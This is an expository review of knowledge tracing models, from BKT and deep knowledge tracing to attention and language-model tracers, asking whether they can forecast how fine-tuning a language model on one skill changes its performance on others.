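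If a network ends with the same vector after 100 fraction problems as after 100 problems on angles, all its forecasts will be the same too, including its forecast for geometry. Ding and Larson concluded that DKT mostly estimates a student's general ability.

Few real students produce such a record, so the network might behave differently on ordinary ones. But Ding and Larson saw a similar pattern in real records, where a right answer usually raised the forecasts for most skills and a wrong answer lowered them. A right answer occasionally lowered many forecasts instead, and Ding and Larson saw this often enough to suggest penalizing it during training.

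They also ran two experiments on how much the recurrent part contributes. In one, they left its weights at their random starting values and trained only the output layer. In the other, they moved answers on the same skill further apart in each student's record, without changing their order. This change would not affect BKT's predictions.

| Dataset | DKT | Only the output layer trained | Answers spread out |
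|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10, duplicates removed | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| KDD Cup algebra data | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| EdNet | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A random network can do this well because its hidden vector still depends on the recent answers. The network mixes these answers into many numbers, and the output layer can learn which combinations of those numbers go with success on each skill. Training the rest of the network adds 0.03 in all three rows, but most of DKT's accuracy doesn't require a learned rule for how practice changes mastery.

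The drop on ASSISTments when the answers are spread out suggests that DKT relies heavily on the last few answers. Students on ASSISTments usually work on one skill at a time, so the last few answers are normally about the same skill as the next question. Those answers would be less useful for a forecast about a different skill.

Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, point out that DKT's output equation has the same form as multidimensional item response theory, with the hidden vector in place of the student's abilities. The difference is that DKT's recurrent network recalculates this vector after every answer.

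Nothing ties any of the 200 numbers to a particular skill. Reversing the sign of one number, along with all the weights going into and out of it, would leave every prediction unchanged. DKT also doesn't require a higher value to help on every task, so a decrease in one of the numbers doesn't have to mean that the student has lost anything.

Vie and Kashima also tried a much simpler output. It adds together one number from the recurrent network, the easiness of the question, the easiness of each skill the question needs, and a credit for each of the student's earlier right and wrong answers on those skills. On fraction problems answered by 536 students, this raised AUC from 0.84 to 0.94. On ASSISTments, AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but the same sum without the recurrent network reached 0.75. On a computer science course at Berkeley, AUC was 0.778 with the network and 0.775 without it.

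Pavlik and Eglington took the same approach further. They had a computer choose the best predictors from a large set of simple quantities, such as the time since a student last practiced a skill and the share of recent answers that were right. On a later ASSISTments dataset, a model with about 100 of these quantities reached 0.788, against 0.773 for DKT. Most of the quantities that mattered most described the difficulty of the question rather than anything about the student.

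### Memory slots and attention

Later neural tracers changed the form of the state. One idea was to split it into slots, so that an answer on fractions would mainly change the slots that fractions use. Ding and Larson describe how the dynamic key-value memory network, published in 2017, does this. Each slot has a fixed key and a changing value. The network compares the question with all the keys and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1. To predict an answer, it reads the weighted average of the values:

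reading = weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

After the answer, it updates every slot in proportion to its weight:

new value = old value × (1 − weight × erase) + weight × add

The network learns how much to erase and add for each combination of question and result.

Suppose there are two slots that both start at 0. Fractions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the slots, and ratios have weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A right answer adds 1 multiplied by each slot's weight and erases nothing. After a right answer on fractions, the slots hold 0.8 and 0.2, so the reading is 0.68 for fractions and 0.50 for ratios. If the student had answered a ratios question correctly instead, both slots would hold 0.5, and the reading for fractions would be 0.50.

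The overlap between the weights for fractions and ratios is the same in both directions, so fractions affect ratios as much as ratios affect fractions. If practice on one skill helps the other more than the reverse, the network has to represent the difference by erasing and adding different amounts.

The slots don't behave like a task-skill map that the network learned by itself, although they look like one. Ding and Larson found that a question used the same slots whether the student got it right or wrong, as one would hope. But when they compared a question with one tag to a question with that tag and another, the two-tag question didn't use all the slots of the one-tag question. The number of slots also made little difference to accuracy, so we can't tell from the data how many skills there are.

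Attention-based tracers predict each answer from the record of past answers, instead of carrying a mastery estimate from one answer to the next. The self-attentive model SAKT weights each past answer by how useful it is for predicting the answer to the new question. If that question is on ratios, SAKT might give a weight of 0.6 to an old answer on ratios, 0.3 to one on fractions and 0.1 to one on angles. An answer from long ago can count as much as the latest one, which is harder to achieve in a recurrent network. SAINT, another attention model, has one part that processes the sequence of exercises and another that combines it with the student's responses.

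Attention tracers are a reasonable design for predicting students, but they store no mastery for practice to change. This makes them less useful for the developer's problem, because the third premise of the analogy is that practice changes mastery by a stable rule.

### Accuracy and the size of the changes

*UNVaMP* (Cook, Zerouali and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs with a new model, also called UNVaMP. The model estimates the student's current knowledge from a recurrent memory, then turns that estimate into a prediction with either a neural network or an item response formula that has one ability for each named skill. The comparison includes Deep-IRT, a version of the slot model that predicts from a single ability and a difficulty. The table shows AUC when the models had only basic information about the answers.

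| Model | ASSISTments 2017 (1,561 students) | EdNet (18,326) | Statistics exercises (478) | Amplify mathematics (107,169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.635 | 0.668 | 0.724 | 0.654 |
| Deep-IRT | 0.687 | 0.697 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| SAINT | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.673 | 0.868 |
| Logistic regression | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.846 | 0.810 |
| UNVaMP, neural output | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| UNVaMP, item response output | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.821 | 0.844 |

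SAINT matches the best model on the largest dataset but does worse than BKT on the smallest, where logistic regression does best. Simpler methods will probably work better for a developer with only a few dozen checkpoints. UNVaMP scores 0.005 to 0.023 worse with the item response output, so a state with named skills doesn't have to be much less accurate than one without them.

Cook and colleagues also varied a penalty on how far the estimated knowledge moves from one answer to the next. On ASSISTments, a small penalty cut the average movement from 0.418 to 0.039, while AUC went from 0.736 to 0.738. The two versions predict answers equally well, but their estimates of how much a student's mastery changes with each question differ by a factor of ten. Accuracy on the next answer therefore hardly constrains the size of these changes, which mastery estimates must get right if they are to forecast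 the effect of training.

The statistics exercises show the same problem. Students took a final test two minutes, one day or three days after practicing. The model without information about elapsed time overestimated their scores, and the error grew with the delay. When the model was given elapsed time, its error after a day or more was close to zero. This version handled forgetting better but had a slightly lower overall AUC, 0.803 against 0.810, so choosing by AUC would have meant picking the version that was worse at predicting change.

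### Language models as tracers of students

A language model can also trace knowledge if it is prompted with a student's record and asked whether the next answer will be right. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues tested this in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) on 64,000 answers from 1,600 students on an online learning platform. Their tracer, SemKT, uses an attention network and the text of the questions.

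| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SemKT | 72.8% |
| SAKT | 72.7% |
| DKT | 71.8% |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned on student answers | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% |
| Always predicting a right answer | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% |

Without fine-tuning, none of the language models beat the constant prediction. They had ten earlier answers from each student, but the researchers think they failed to pick up that students usually get more questions right than wrong. Fine-tuning brought even a very small model to within a point of DKT, so the models seem to have lacked data about students rather than general intelligence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimate that 40 predictions for each of 100,000 students would cost less than $2 with any of the specialized tracers, and between $1,230 and $24,741 with the language models.

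In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking on ASSISTments. DKT had an AUC of 0.83, while Llama 3 8B had 0.69 before fine-tuning and 0.77 after. Fine-tuning took 198 hours on two high-end processors, whereas DKT trained in 51 seconds on a much weaker one.

These language models are all small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do. The prompts also matter. Hooshyar and colleagues gave Llama a quiz number, the name of the skill and the result, but not the question. They cite work by Li and colleagues in which the large models GPT-4 and GLM-4 matched deep tracers at predicting the next answer when the prompts contained rich descriptions of the questions.

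Hooshyar and colleagues also checked whether each model's estimate of a student's mastery of a skill rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. Llama's estimate moved the wrong way 50% of the time before fine-tuning, no better than chance, and 45% afterwards. DKT predicted answers best and had the lowest rate, but its estimate still moved the wrong way 41% of the time. They nonetheless present DKT as the stable and coherent alternative.

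## What students' answers reveal about transfer between skills

When a pupil gets a fractions question right, DKT usually raises its forecast that the pupil will get a ratios question right. This could be justified because the pupil was already good at both topics, or because the work on fractions taught the pupil something that helps with ratios.

If the aim is only to predict the pupil's next answer, it doesn't matter which reason is correct. But a teacher who is deciding whether to assign more fractions needs to know whether the practice helps, and so does a developer who wants to know what mathematics training will do to coding. Both of them need this quantity:

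effect of practicing A on B = expected score on B if the student practices A − expected score on B if the same student does not

According to the analogy's fourth premise, relations between skills that show up in learners' answers reveal this effect.

### Two groups of students and no transfer

Suppose half the students in a course answer 90% of questions correctly on both A and B, and the other half answer 30% correctly. Practice on A never affects B. Now give 1,000 of these students one question on A:

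| Result on A | Strong students | Weak students | Expected score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 450 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 50 | 350 | 0.375 |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 0.60 |

A right answer on A raises the forecast for B from 0.60 to 0.75, because three quarters of the students who answered A correctly are strong. That forecast is correct, but nobody has become better at B, and the average forecast for B over all 1,000 students is still 0.60. A tracer could therefore predict later answers as well as possible and still not help a teacher decide whether to assign A.

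In this example, the correlation between students' answers on A and B is 0.375. Khajah and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.39, in ASSISTments between students' accuracy on earlier skills and on the next one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the ASSISTments figure averages many answers per student, but a correlation of this size can arise without any transfer.

### The influence score

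Piech and colleagues used DKT's forecasts to map the relations between exercises. They gave every ordered pair of exercises an influence score:

J_ij = y(j|i) / Σ_k y(j|k)

Here y(j|i) is the network's forecast for exercise j when the student's only answer so far is a correct one on exercise i. The denominator sums the forecasts for j over every first exercise k, so the scores for influences on j add up to 1.

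This score measures how much a right answer on i counts as evidence about j. It does not compare students who practiced i with students who didn't. If the example also includes a skill C on which both groups score 60%, a right answer on C carries no information about ability, so the forecast for B stays at 0.60. The forecast is 0.75 after a right answer on A or on B itself. The influence of A on B is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.60), or 0.36, and the influence of C on B is 0.29. A appears to matter more for B than C does, although practicing either one has no effect on B.

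The score also can't be negative. If a right answer on A lowered the forecast for B to 0.10, the influence of A on B would be small but still above zero, so a map of influence scores can't represent negative transfer.

The scores also differ by direction. A higher score from A to B than from B to A doesn't establish that A is a prerequisite for B, because the difference can arise without any learning. Suppose there are only two skills: A, with success rates of 90% and 30% in the two groups, and D, with rates of 80% and 60%. The influence of A on D is 0.51 and the influence of D on A is 0.46. A looks like the prerequisite only because it separates strong students from weak ones more sharply.

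### Prerequisites in DKT's graphs

Piech and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the score recovers prerequisites. Their clearest result comes from simulated students. The graph of influences grouped the exercises perfectly into the simulation's five hidden concepts, and it linked the 5th exercise to the 22nd, the next one on the same concept. But in that simulation, answering an exercise raised the student's skill at its concept. Each answer was both good evidence of how the student would do on other exercises on that concept and good practice for them, so either could have produced the perfect grouping.

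Piech and colleagues used DKT to draw a graph of 69 kinds of eighth-grade exercise from real students' records at Khan Academy, then labeled the clusters by hand. The clusters looked sensible, with separate ones for topics such as exponents, angles and systems of equations. The researchers also drew two simpler graphs from the same records, one based on how often students went from exercise A to exercise B, and the other on how often students got B right after getting A right earlier. Both looked quite different from DKT's graph, which suggests that DKT had not just picked up one of those simple patterns. But the differences don't establish which graph is correct. Testing that would require giving students practice on one exercise and measuring how well they do on another.

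DKT's links would at least be more plausible as routes for transfer if they followed the content of the questions. Karbasi, Saiedi and colleagues (2026) checked this on three ASSISTments datasets in *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Learn Semantic Relations Between Knowledge Components?*. They measured how similar the questions for each pair of skills were using embedding models, which turn text into vectors so that similar texts end up close together. They then correlated these similarities with DKT's influence scores, averaged over the two directions for each pair. For comparison, they counted how many students had met both skills in the training data.

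| Dataset | Best correlation with question meaning | Correlation with skills met by the same students |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The figures for meaning are the best Karbasi and colleagues found across many embedding models and nine ways of combining the questions, so the comparison favors meaning. Even so, on two of the three datasets, DKT's links correlated more strongly with which skills students happened to meet than with meaning. All the correlations are weak, possibly because the influence scores are noisy. Karbasi and colleagues did not retrain DKT to see whether it would produce the same graph again.

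### The curriculum experiment

Piech and colleagues also used DKT to choose the order of practice on five ASSISTments skills. They compared blocking, in which a student does a series of exercises of one type before moving on, with mixing the types. They also tried a planner that used DKT to search for the exercise with the best predicted results, looking either one or eight exercises ahead.

For each method of ordering exercises, "Deep Knowledge Tracing" used its model, DKT, to simulate a student's answers to 30 exercises and recorded the average probability the model then gave of correct answers to future questions. It repeated this 500 times. Blocking beat mixing and did about as well as planning one exercise ahead. Planning eight exercises ahead led to higher predicted knowledge after fewer exercises.

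No student followed any of these curricula. DKT both produced the answers and measured success, so any mistake it makes about the effects of practice would count as a real gain or loss. The longer-range planner was almost guaranteed to succeed, because it chose exercises to maximize predicted accuracy, which was also the outcome. The advantage for blocking is more surprising because it contradicts the experiments with real students that Khajah and colleagues cite, in which mixing two skills led to better performance. One possible explanation is that ASSISTments students usually work on one skill at a time, so DKT had few mixed sequences to learn from.

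Piech and colleagues planned a controlled experiment at Khan Academy in which DKT would propose exercises to real students. The experiment would have provided the missing outcome data.

### Does removing cycles make a graph causal?

Hong, Karbasi and Pottie (2025), in *Extracting Causal Relations in Deep Knowledge Tracing*, argued that DKT succeeds because it learns prerequisites as a causal structure. They computed influence scores between skills on three ASSISTments datasets and deleted the weakest links until no path led back to its starting point. This left a directed acyclic graph, the usual way to draw causal relations. They then retrained DKT on students' answers for only the skills that still had a link, and compared its AUC with the average for five random sets of equally many skills.

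They also tried a modified score, for which they gave DKT right answers on a skill until its predictions stopped changing, instead of giving it just one.

| Dataset | Linked skills, original score | Random skills | Linked skills, modified score | Random skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.905 | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.851 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.721 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.718 | 0.704 | 0.712 | 0.703 |

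The linked skills came out ahead in all six comparisons, but only two of the gaps were larger than two standard deviations of the random sets.

Even a large gap wouldn't support the causal reading. Deleting enough links removes the cycles from any graph, including one whose links all come from differences in ability. The deletion also tends to keep skills that are easy to predict. In the two-group example, skills like C, on which strong and weak students do equally well, have the weakest links, so they drop out first. DKT would then predict the remaining skills better than a random selection, even though practice on one skill never affects another. Hong and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the two kinds of set may differ in difficulty, the concepts they cover and the students who worked on them.

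Their experiment also doesn't test one-way links against two-way links, although they say it does. They removed skills from the data, but the retrained network could still learn links in both directions between the remaining skills.

Some individual arrows do look right. With the modified score, Pie Charts 1 leads to Pie Charts 2, and both lead to Pie Charts 3. The modified score also seems to fix some strange results. After one right answer on adding and subtracting decimals, DKT's three highest forecasts for other skills were for congruence, the volume of prisms, and angles on a transversal. After a hundred, they were for ordering integers, multiplying and dividing integers, and adding whole numbers.

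That list is more sensible, but it may have little to do with decimals. Ding and Larson found that a long run of right answers puts DKT in nearly the same state whichever skill the student practiced, so the three skills could just be ones that strong students find easy. The modified score makes this worse because it divides by the sum of the forecasts over all the skills that might benefit, rather than over the possible sources. An easy skill therefore tends to get a high score from every other skill.

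Karbasi's dissertation, *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes the same study, but its abstract describes the relations more cautiously, as "prerequisite-like dependencies". In *A Conceptual Model for End-to-End Causal Discovery in Knowledge Tracing*, Kumar, Feng and colleagues (2023) ruled out cycles by having their version of DKT learn an order for the skills and let each skill affect only those after it. Their model was among the top entries in one task of a 2022 competition on causal relations in education, but the organizers had not released the true relations, so Kumar and colleagues could not check in detail which links were right.

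### Transfer modules and outside tests

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Load and Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Domain Knowledge Tracing*, built transfer into the tracer. A language model reads each question and lists the concepts it needs, their prerequisites in the same subject, and related concepts in other subjects. After each answer, the tracer updates the student's state on the question's main concept. It then passes information to the linked concepts, first in the same subject and then in others. A right answer on trigonometry can therefore raise the predicted chance of a right answer to a physics question on forces.

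On records from 1,081 junior high school students in mathematics, physics and English, this tracer reached an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.914 for the best of 11 competitors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the two transfer steps with a single combined step, AUC fell by between 0.005 and 0.016 on their four datasets. But the combined step still passes information between concepts, so this comparison doesn't show what happens without any transfer module. Even removing the module entirely wouldn't show whether practice transfers, because passing on evidence about ability improves predictions either way, as in the two-group example. Twenty experts also rated concept graphs produced by various language models, but rating a link as plausible doesn't measure its effect.

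A harder test is to predict how students do outside the tutoring system. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019), in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, knew of no earlier work that had done this for DKT or its successors. In their data, 598 sixth-graders practiced four decimal skills and then took a separate 43-question test. They correlated the test scores with estimates from DKT, BKT, and performance factors analysis (PFA), a logistic regression on a student's past right and wrong answers. For BKT and PFA, they tried both the final estimate and the average forecast over the questions the student had practiced.

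| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Completing sequences | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT, average | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| PFA, average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PFA, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| BKT, average | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

DKT's estimates predict scores on the outside test reasonably well, but so do those from a simple regression. Oddly, the average estimate usually predicts better than the final one, which ought to be closer to what the student knew when the test began. Scruggs and colleagues suggest that the average also captures how much a student struggled before reaching mastery. If so, the average is partly a measure of general ability.

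This kind of test checks whether an estimate of a student's level remains accurate elsewhere. It doesn't measure transfer between skills, because all the students practiced all four. To learn whether practice in ordering decimals helps with adding them, one would need to compare students who had practiced ordering with students who had not.

### Experiments on the amount and order of practice

Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009), in *Learning Factors Transfer Analysis*, used data in which the amount of practice varied. The software gave 361 middle-school students 34 kinds of question on fractions, decimals and percentages, and each kind appeared zero, one, two or four times at random. For every ordered pair of kinds, A and B, Pavlik and colleagues compared two models of the students' answers. The first predicts a student's chance of answering A correctly from only the student's earlier answers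 to A. The second also counts earlier answers to B, by the same amount as they count toward B.

Suppose each right answer on B adds 0.3 to the log-odds of success on B, and each wrong answer adds 0.1. Two right answers and one wrong then add 0.7. The linked model also adds this 0.7 to the log-odds of success on A, so if a student's chance on A would otherwise be 50%, it predicts 67%, while the unlinked model predicts 50%. The program keeps the link if the linked model fits the students' answers sufficiently better.

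The resulting network of links predicted the answers of students not used in the fitting better than a model with no links or one with the same number of links placed at random. The links are closer to an estimate of transfer than the influence score is, because they are based on practice that the software assigned at random. But the model has no term for a student's ability, and the software randomized how often students practiced B, not how many of those questions they got right. In the two-group example, right answers on B would still identify strong students, so the program could link B to A.

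There is some sign that this happened. One large cluster combined place-value questions with a simple algebra question, 3 × y = 9, and each kind of question in it shared its skill with at least 13 others. Pavlik and colleagues said that the cluster might represent basic proficiency or general intelligence. A strict threshold removes weak links, but links due to ability can be strong, so it may not remove them as Pavlik and colleagues hoped.

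A later experiment avoids most of this problem. *A Measurement Model of Microgenetic Transfer for Improving Instructional Outcomes* (Pavlik, Yudelson and Koedinger, 2015) analyzed answers from 247 students on finding the least common multiple of two numbers. Multiplying the numbers gives the right answer for some pairs, such as 4 and 5, but not for others, such as 4 and 6, where the answer is 12 rather than 24. The software presented the questions in random order and showed the correct answer after each mistake.

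| Kind of question | Asked first | Asked second, after a "multiplying works" question | Asked second, after a "multiplying fails" question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying works | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Multiplying fails | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Each figure is the share of students who answered correctly, out of everyone who saw the questions in a given order, whether or not they got the first one right. In the two-group example, shares calculated this way would be the same in every column.

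Starting with a question where multiplying fails raised success by 0.30 on questions where multiplying works. The reverse order raised success by only 0.04 on the harder questions, where multiplying fails. With about 60 students in each order, chance could easily explain the 0.04 but not the 0.30. A plausible explanation is that students who see 20 as the answer for 4 and 5 conclude that they should always multiply. Averaged over all 16 questions, the effects were smaller but had the same pattern.

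Transfer can thus be strong in one direction and close to zero in the other. A task-skill map that assigns both kinds of question to one skill could not represent this difference. The 2015 analysis therefore gives each direction its own parameters, which can be negative. It also has a term for each student's prior ability. Without one, according to the paper, the estimates of transfer would mostly reflect what students already knew.

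Other evidence also suggests that transfer depends on what tasks have in common. Koedinger, Yudelson and Pavlik (2016), in *Testing Theories of Transfer Using Error Rate Learning Curves*, compared models in which practice strengthens specific components of knowledge with models in which it strengthens broad mental faculties. Across eight datasets, the component models predicted and explained students' answers better.

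### What randomized practice would add

Averaging DKT's forecasts over right and wrong answers repairs the influence score only if strong and weak students are equally likely to practice A. In the two-group example, this gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375, or 0.60, which correctly implies that practicing A has no effect on B.

In ordinary tutoring records, students who practiced skill A often differ in ability from those who didn't. Suppose a tutor lets students move on to A once they have done well on other skills, so that 80% of strong students practice A but only 20% of weak ones do. The students who practiced A then score 0.78 on skill B, and the others score 0.42. Practice on A appears to add 0.36, although its true effect on B is zero. If the tutor assigned practice on A by coin toss instead, both groups would score 0.60.

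Adjusting for ability helps with this, but it corrects only for differences between students that the model includes. It wouldn't account for a student practicing both A and B at home in the same week. Random assignment balances such differences on average, including unmeasured ones.

Measuring transfer this way takes many students. With 1,000 students who practice A, 1,000 who don't, and one question on B for each, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.02, which is just enough to detect an effect of 0.05. Measuring transfer among 50 skills would take 51,000 students, with 1,000 practicing each skill and 1,000 getting no extra practice, and every student would have to take a test on all 50 skills. Few schools could arrange an experiment of that size. A developer fine-tuning language models can start every training run from a copy of the same checkpoint, so the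 models are identical before training begins.

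## What corresponds to a student, an answer and a practice session in a language model

By copying a checkpoint, a developer can make the controlled comparison that tutoring records lack. To use the results in a knowledge tracing model, the developer has to decide what in fine-tuning corresponds to the student, the answer and the practice session. The table shows a natural way to match them.

| In a tutoring system | In fine-tuning | Where the match is poor |
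|---|---|---|
| Student | Checkpoint | A developer can copy a checkpoint and go back to it |
| Question | Test item | Answering it does not change the model |
| Practice session | Training episode | It has no standard size |
| Response sequence | Log of tests and training episodes | It has two kinds of entry instead of one |
| Class of students | Set of training runs | There are few runs, often from one base model |

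A checkpoint corresponds to a student at one moment, and a training run, which passes through a series of checkpoints, corresponds to the student over a whole term. The weights alone may not capture the student's full state. Optimizers such as AdamW also keep running averages of recent gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. Two copies with identical weights can therefore train differently if only one keeps these averages. Liu and colleagues avoid this by resetting the averages before every run.

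### Tests that teach nothing

A student who answers a tutor's question both gives evidence of what they know and gets practice, so BKT applies Bayes' rule and its learning step after every answer. When a developer tests a checkpoint, only Bayes' rule applies, because testing leaves the weights unchanged.

Keeping the learning step would cause large errors. With a learning probability of 0.1, BKT predicts that average mastery will rise from 0.30 to 0.91 over twenty questions, but a checkpoint's mastery does not change when it answers test questions.

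In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written solutions without attempting the problems itself, so training changes its skills but produces no right or wrong answers. The log therefore needs separate entries for training episodes and for tests, which measure skills without changing them.

Some education researchers had already separated measuring skills from changing them. Lan, Studer and Baraniuk (2013), in *Time-varying Learning and Content Analytics via Sparse Factor Analysis*, used questions to measure a student's skills and let each learning resource, such as a textbook section or a video, change them. *Latent Skill Embedding for Personalized Lesson Sequence Recommendation* (2016) also separates lessons from assessments, but its lessons can never lower a skill. Lan and colleagues let a resource lower a skill because misleading or off-topic material might confuse students.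 A developer needs a model that allows negative effects, because fine-tuning can make a language model worse at other tasks.

Reinforcement learning is closer to tutoring because the model attempts each problem, and the graded attempts determine how training changes the weights. The same answers therefore serve as both evidence and practice.

Earlier questions that remain in a language model's context can also affect its later answers, even though its weights stay fixed. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) fits a hidden Markov model to a language model's successes and failures over successive tasks in one session. The Markov model's hidden state describes the condition of the interaction, with no training involved. To measure the checkpoint itself, a developer can start every test item in a fresh context.

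Testing a language model doesn't change it, so developers can ask as many questions as their budget allows. Tutors have to limit their questions. *Visual Knowledge Tracing* (Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha, 2022), a study of people learning to classify images, notes that asking for more answers at each step would leave time for fewer teaching examples. More questions make the measurement more precise, which matters when transfer is small. If two checkpoints each score about 60% on separate sets of 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7 percentage points. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error drops to about 2 points.

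### How much practice is one episode?

BKT treats every exercise as one chance to learn. This is crude, but exercises on the same skill in a tutoring program are at least roughly alike. Training episodes can differ greatly in their data, number of steps, learning rate, training method and which weights they update.

In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, an episode trains a small adapter with eight updates on a total of 32 examples, at a learning rate of 0.0001. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) instead updated all of a model's weights, at a learning rate of 0.000002. A log entry of only "trained on mathematics" could refer to either procedure.

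In tests by Liu and colleagues, the effects of training did not scale closely with the number of steps, so sixteen steps could not be treated as twice as much practice as eight. When they changed the number of steps from eight to four or sixteen, the median relative error was 0.75, where 0 would mean that the effects scaled exactly in proportion. Adding up the effects of separate training sets to predict the effect of a mixture worked better, but the median relative error was still 0.34.

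A tracer would therefore do better to treat each combination of dataset and training recipe as a separate kind of practice. Eight steps and sixteen steps on the same mathematics dataset would count as different kinds, unless the developer had enough runs to fit a curve across step counts. Supervised and reinforcement learning would also need separate entries, because Huan and colleagues found that training a model on mathematics moved its coding score in opposite directions under the two methods. Each distinction makes the log more accurate but leaves fewer runs to estimate each effect from.

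### A small class of close relatives

Fine-tuning runs are already scarce compared with the data used to train DKT. Kondapaneni and colleagues describe DKT's training sets as containing thousands of learners and tens of thousands of interactions. Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 85 tasks each, and OLMo-7B-Instruct on 142. Liu and colleagues studied 135 checkpoints from 15 runs, with three runs in each of five model families and nine checkpoints per run.

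The 135 checkpoints contain less information than 135 unrelated students would, because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another. If groups of m learners have a correlation of r within each group, the effective number of learners for estimating an average is about

effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the correlation within a run is 0.8, 135 checkpoints in groups of nine carry as much information as 135 / (1 + 8 × 0.8) ≈ 18 independent ones. The real number could be lower, because runs from the same model family also resemble one another.

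The *TuneAhead* study has many more runs, but they all use the same model. This is like giving 1,300 copies of one pupil a different lesson each. A teacher would learn a lot about the lessons from the results, but very little about how their effects vary between pupils.

That variation seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues analyzed their five families together, letting the effects of a training set differ by family reduced the squared prediction error by 17% overall and by 48% for science training. These figures come from new runs in families already used to fit the prediction model, so they don't show that the differences are predictable for a new family. A tracer fitted to one base model might work well for it but fail on the next one the developer adopts.

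### What a developer can do that a teacher cannot

Small samples are less of a problem when every comparison starts from identical copies of the model. Liu and colleagues start each trial run from the same saved state, then restore the adapter and check that it matches the original exactly.

The remaining noise comes from measurement error and the randomness of training, and a developer can reduce both by repeating the training and measurement. Liu and colleagues trained GLM-4-9B on science questions five times from each of 27 checkpoints. At every checkpoint, all five runs moved the science measure in the same direction, so one run would have been enough to show the direction of the effect. Longer training might give more varied results.

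Developers can also inspect a model's weights and gradients, while a tutor can only observe what a student does. Simple measures of how related two tasks are have predicted little so far, so looking inside the model does not yet appear to replace tracing. Jin and Ren compared how much OLMo-1B forgot individual documents with several measures of how similar those documents were to the training task, including the similarity of their text and gradients. All of the correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

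### The simplest tracer for fine-tuning

A tracer that respects these differences needs one equation for tests and another for training. Its state is a list of skill levels on the log-odds scale, the scale that item response theory uses for the gap between ability and difficulty. If each test draws on one skill and all its questions have difficulty 0, the test equation is the item response formula with the skill level in place of the gap. The training equation is

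new levels = old levels + effects of the episode

The effects are a list of numbers, one for each skill, and any of them can be negative. Suppose a checkpoint scores 50% on A and 60% on B. Its levels are 0 on A and ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, on B. Training on A raises the level on A by 0.8 and lowers the level on B by 0.3. Later training on B lowers the level on A by 0.1 and raises the level on B by 0.6.

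| Stage | Level on A | Level on B | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00 | 0.41 | 50% | 60% |
| After training on A | 0.80 | 0.11 | 69% | 53% |
| After training on B as well | 0.70 | 0.71 | 67% | 67% |

After training on A, a tracer with independent skills would still predict 60% on B. It could correct this prediction after the developer tested B again, but by then the developer would have paid for the training run the forecast was meant to help evaluate.

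Tests also improve the new tracer's estimates. Suppose its forecast level of 0.11 for B has a standard error of 0.2, and the trained model then gets 56 of 100 questions on B right. That score corresponds to a level of 0.24, also with a standard error of about 0.2. Since the forecast and the measurement are equally reliable, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 0.17, which corresponds to a score of 54%. This procedure is called a Kalman filter, and Lan and colleagues use an approximate version that can update the estimate from individual right and wrong answers.

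The additive rule is almost certainly too simple. It implies that training on A and then B has the same result as training on B and then A. It also has no diminishing returns, so ten identical episodes on A would reduce the predicted score on B to 7%. Lan and colleagues' full equation is more flexible:

new levels = old levels + D × old levels + effects + random noise

D is a table that lets the benefit of a lesson depend on what the student already knows, so knowing algebra well might make a calculus lesson more useful. The entries in D can't be negative, so a lesson can never add less to a skill level as that level rises. That restriction may suit a short course, but a developer would probably have to drop it, since repeated training on the same data tends to add less and less.

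The −0.3 is the hardest number to get. If the developer got it from an earlier run by training the same checkpoint on A and testing it on B, the tracer is just looking up an entry in a transfer matrix. It makes a forecast only if it can apply the number to a different checkpoint, or work out the effects of a new dataset from the skills that the dataset exercises.

Shared skills could greatly reduce the number of effects to estimate for each dataset. If 50 tests drew on only three skills, there would be three effects to estimate instead of the 50 required if each test had its own skill. Running a few of the tests after training might then be enough to estimate the effects on the rest.

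### Has anyone tried it?

As of early December 2026, no preprint appears to have fitted a knowledge tracing model to a sequence of fine-tuning episodes and used it to predict performance on tasks the language model was not fine-tuned on. Several projects have some of the necessary components.

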